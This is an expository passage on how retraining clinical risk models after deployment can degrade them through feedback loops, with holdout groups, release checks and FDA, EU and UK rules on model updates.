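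The program simulated doctors acting on the model by changing a fixed share of correctly predicted deaths into survivals. It also changed 1% of correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent patients who received too little attention because of a low score. After each retraining, the team reset the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of deaths.

Even when doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. Average specificity across all the retrainings was 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of these deaths and 0.41 when they prevented half, compared with 0.60 when the model had no influence. The losses levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive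 models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the version of the study published that year, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining.

The simulated neglect may account for much of this. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, the model flags 90 of them, and a 5% rate changes four or five of those deaths to survivals. With a specificity of 0.44, the neglect rule adds about four deaths among patients the model classifies as low-risk. The hospital then has to lower its threshold to flag 90% of deaths, and accept many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining harms a model even without neglect, but the main figures combine both effects.

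One model can also spoil the data used to train another. When the team simulated using a kidney-injury model to prevent half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury disappeared from the records. A new model for predicting death, trained on those records, had a specificity of 0.54, down from 0.63.

Losses appear smaller with CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff about deteriorating patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act on those they agreed with.

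The Toronto team then simulated retraining at several rates of prevention. A rate of 10% came closest to what they had observed. At that rate, each retraining reduced AUROC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time. In Vaid's simulation, AUROC fell by nearly 10% at a prevention rate of only 5%. The Toronto figure is probably the better guide for that hospital because it was based partly on real alerts, but 100 alerts are too few to estimate the prevention rate precisely.

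### Finding the risk without the model

One solution is to keep a random group of patients outside the model's influence. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose calculating no score for this "holdout" group, giving them usual care, and training the next version of the model on them alone. Patients whom the model flagged but doctors chose not to treat can't replace this group, because doctors may have had good reasons for that choice.

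The size of the group involves a trade-off. Suppose there are $N$ patients and the hospital holds out $n$. Each held-out patient loses a benefit worth $k$, and errors in the updated model cost each of the others $c/n$. The total cost is

$$C(n) = kn + (N-n)\frac{c}{n}$$

The cost is lowest at $n = \sqrt{cN/k}$, so a health service with four times as many patients needs to hold out only twice as many. For repeated updates, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$, whereas the cost of a lasting bias grows in proportion to $N$.

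That argument is stronger for large populations than for a single hospital early in an outbreak, which has few patients. If the hospital held out 100 of the patients with a 30% risk, about 30 would die instead of 18, unless doctors recognized the danger without the model. The hospital would still know the risk only to within about 9 percentage points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that without a holdout group, errors affect everyone. Their answer is more persuasive before anyone has shown that the model saves lives, because withholding a model known to save lives is much harder to defend.

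Another approach is to record which predictions staff acted on. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid as recommending that health systems start promptly. In the simulation, the team tried giving the model this information as an extra feature, and also tried removing the affected patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance. Models tended to overfit to the extra feature, and removing patients left fewer deaths to learn from.

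Colacci and colleagues tested removing patients who had triggered an alert but had no bad outcome, and report that this may reduce the damage from retraining. But in the worked example, it would remove all 820 survivors and leave the 180 patients who died, so the recorded risk would rise from 18% to 100%. The method may help a model rank patients, but the hospital would have to correct the model's probabilities separately.

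Causal adjustment instead estimates the missing outcomes from similar patients who received no extra treatment. Suppose doctors treat 800 of the 1,000 patients, and 60 of the other 200 die. The resulting estimate of 30% is right if the two groups are alike. If doctors left out patients who looked healthier in ways the records don't show, the estimate will be too low. If they treated everyone, there is no untreated group to use for comparison. Feng and colleagues warn that for continuous monitoring, such assumptions have to hold at every point in time. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note that researchers don't agree on which measures to monitor when a model affects its own outcomes.

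### A release check, step by step

Whether a hospital updates the breathing model on a schedule or after a detected shift, as in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, it could check the update as follows.

1. **Freeze the candidate.** The team saves the new weights, the data preparation and the alarm threshold under one version number. Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023), in *MLHOps*, describe a model registry for storing such versions.
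2. **Test it on each earlier domain.** The old and new versions score the same fixed sets of patients from before the pandemic and from each wave. The team must never train on these patients or put them in a replay store. Sets from before the model's first release are especially valuable because its predictions could not have affected their outcomes. They are also stored patient records, so privacy law applies to them.
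3. **Test it on recent patients.** These patients should have arrived after the training data ended, and their outcomes must be known. If the outcome requires judgement, the assessors shouldn't see the predictions. Feng and colleagues cite an update of a delirium model that took this precaution.
4. **Check calibration and the threshold.** The team compares predicted with observed risk in each test set, applies its limits for subgroups, and counts how many alarms the wards would receive. In Vaid's simulation, sensitivity and specificity fluctuated widely from one period to the next, even though the team reset the threshold each time.
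5. **Run a silent trial.** The new version makes predictions on live data beside the current one, but staff see only the current predictions. This can reveal missing laboratory results, wrong units or slow data feeds that don't appear in cleaned records.
6. **Release it with a way back.** The hospital keeps the old version ready to run and decides in advance which results will trigger a return to it, and who makes that decision.

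A silent trial can favour a harmful update. In the worked example, the current model predicts a 30% risk of death, its alarms prompt treatment, and 18% of the patients die. The candidate model, running silently, predicts 18% and looks perfectly calibrated, but only because the current model's alarms led to treatment. Releasing the candidate would stop that treatment. The hospital can detect this problem by comparing the candidate's predictions with outcomes in a holdout group, or by releasing it first on a few randomly chosen wards and monitoring deaths as well as accuracy.

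After a hospital returns to the old version of a model, the outcomes recorded in the meantime still reflect care under the new one. The hospital therefore needs to record which version's predictions each patient's doctors saw.

### How approved updates can add up to a decline

If a hospital approves any update whose AUROC is at most 0.01 below that of the current version, ten updates could each pass and together lower the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.75. To prevent this, the hospital can also compare every candidate with a fixed reference version on the same patients and limit the total drop in AUROC.

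Harmful updates can also pass a release test by chance. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing and developers submit 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same test patients adds to the risk, because developers will tend to keep changes that happen to work well for those patients.

Among the updating procedures that Feng and colleagues review, online hypothesis testing offers the strongest guarantees for approving repeated changes to complex models. It treats the updating program as a black box and only accepts or rejects the changes that program proposes. One simple version divides a total error budget among the tests. With a budget of 5%, the first test could use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5%.

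Stricter tests need more patients. If the hospital plans 20 tests at a significance level of 0.25% each, every test needs roughly twice as many patients as it would at 5% to have the same chance of recognizing a good update. Feng and colleagues judge that frequent recalibration has weaker guarantees than this kind of testing, but it is simpler and can respond faster.

All these guarantees assume that the incoming patients are independent draws from the same target population. An outbreak violates that assumption, because next month's patients may differ from those in the test. A guarantee about average performance also doesn't cover every subgroup or month. The error budget limits only one cause of decline, so the hospital still has to monitor the model after release.

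### What regulators allow

In the United States, a company can agree on future updates with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their impact. Once the FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new marketing application. The guidance isn't legally binding, but section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides the exemption.

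For the breathing model, a plan might allow monthly recalibration within set limits, provided each update uses a minimum number of recent patients and passes a fixed release test. A change outside the plan, such as extending the model to children, could require a new application. Even a plan written in 2019, before COVID-19 was known, could have allowed recalibration after a sharp change in the outcome rate.

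*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) called an earlier FDA proposal for such updating "potentially seriously flawed" because of the feedback problem. The criticism still matters for any plan that tests updates only on outcomes the model has influenced.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the EU's check before a product goes on the market. Changes that the developer set out at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

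AI medical devices can't yet rely on that exemption. The Act as adopted applies these duties to them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation governs updates. If an independent assessor (a "notified body") has certified a device's technical documentation, it must also approve any change that could affect safety or performance, as new weights in a risk model easily could. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the EU treated every update as a new score needing approval, which overstates the rule but conveys how difficult updating can be.

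In 2023, the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guiding principles for change control plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users. The principles don't exempt any update from review, and at the end of 2025 the law for Great Britain had no equivalent of the American exemption. Companies whose devices needed outside approval therefore still had to get significant changes assessed. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

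All three systems have emergency routes, but these mainly speed up access to products that haven't completed the normal process. The FDA can issue an emergency use authorization, as it did in 2020 for CLEWICU, a program that predicts respiratory failure in intensive care. Article 59 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a national authority permit a specific device in the interest of public health or patient safety, and the MHRA can authorize exceptional use. An emergency doesn't automatically widen an existing change control plan, so a company that wants to recalibrate within weeks of an outbreak needs a plan that already covers recalibration.
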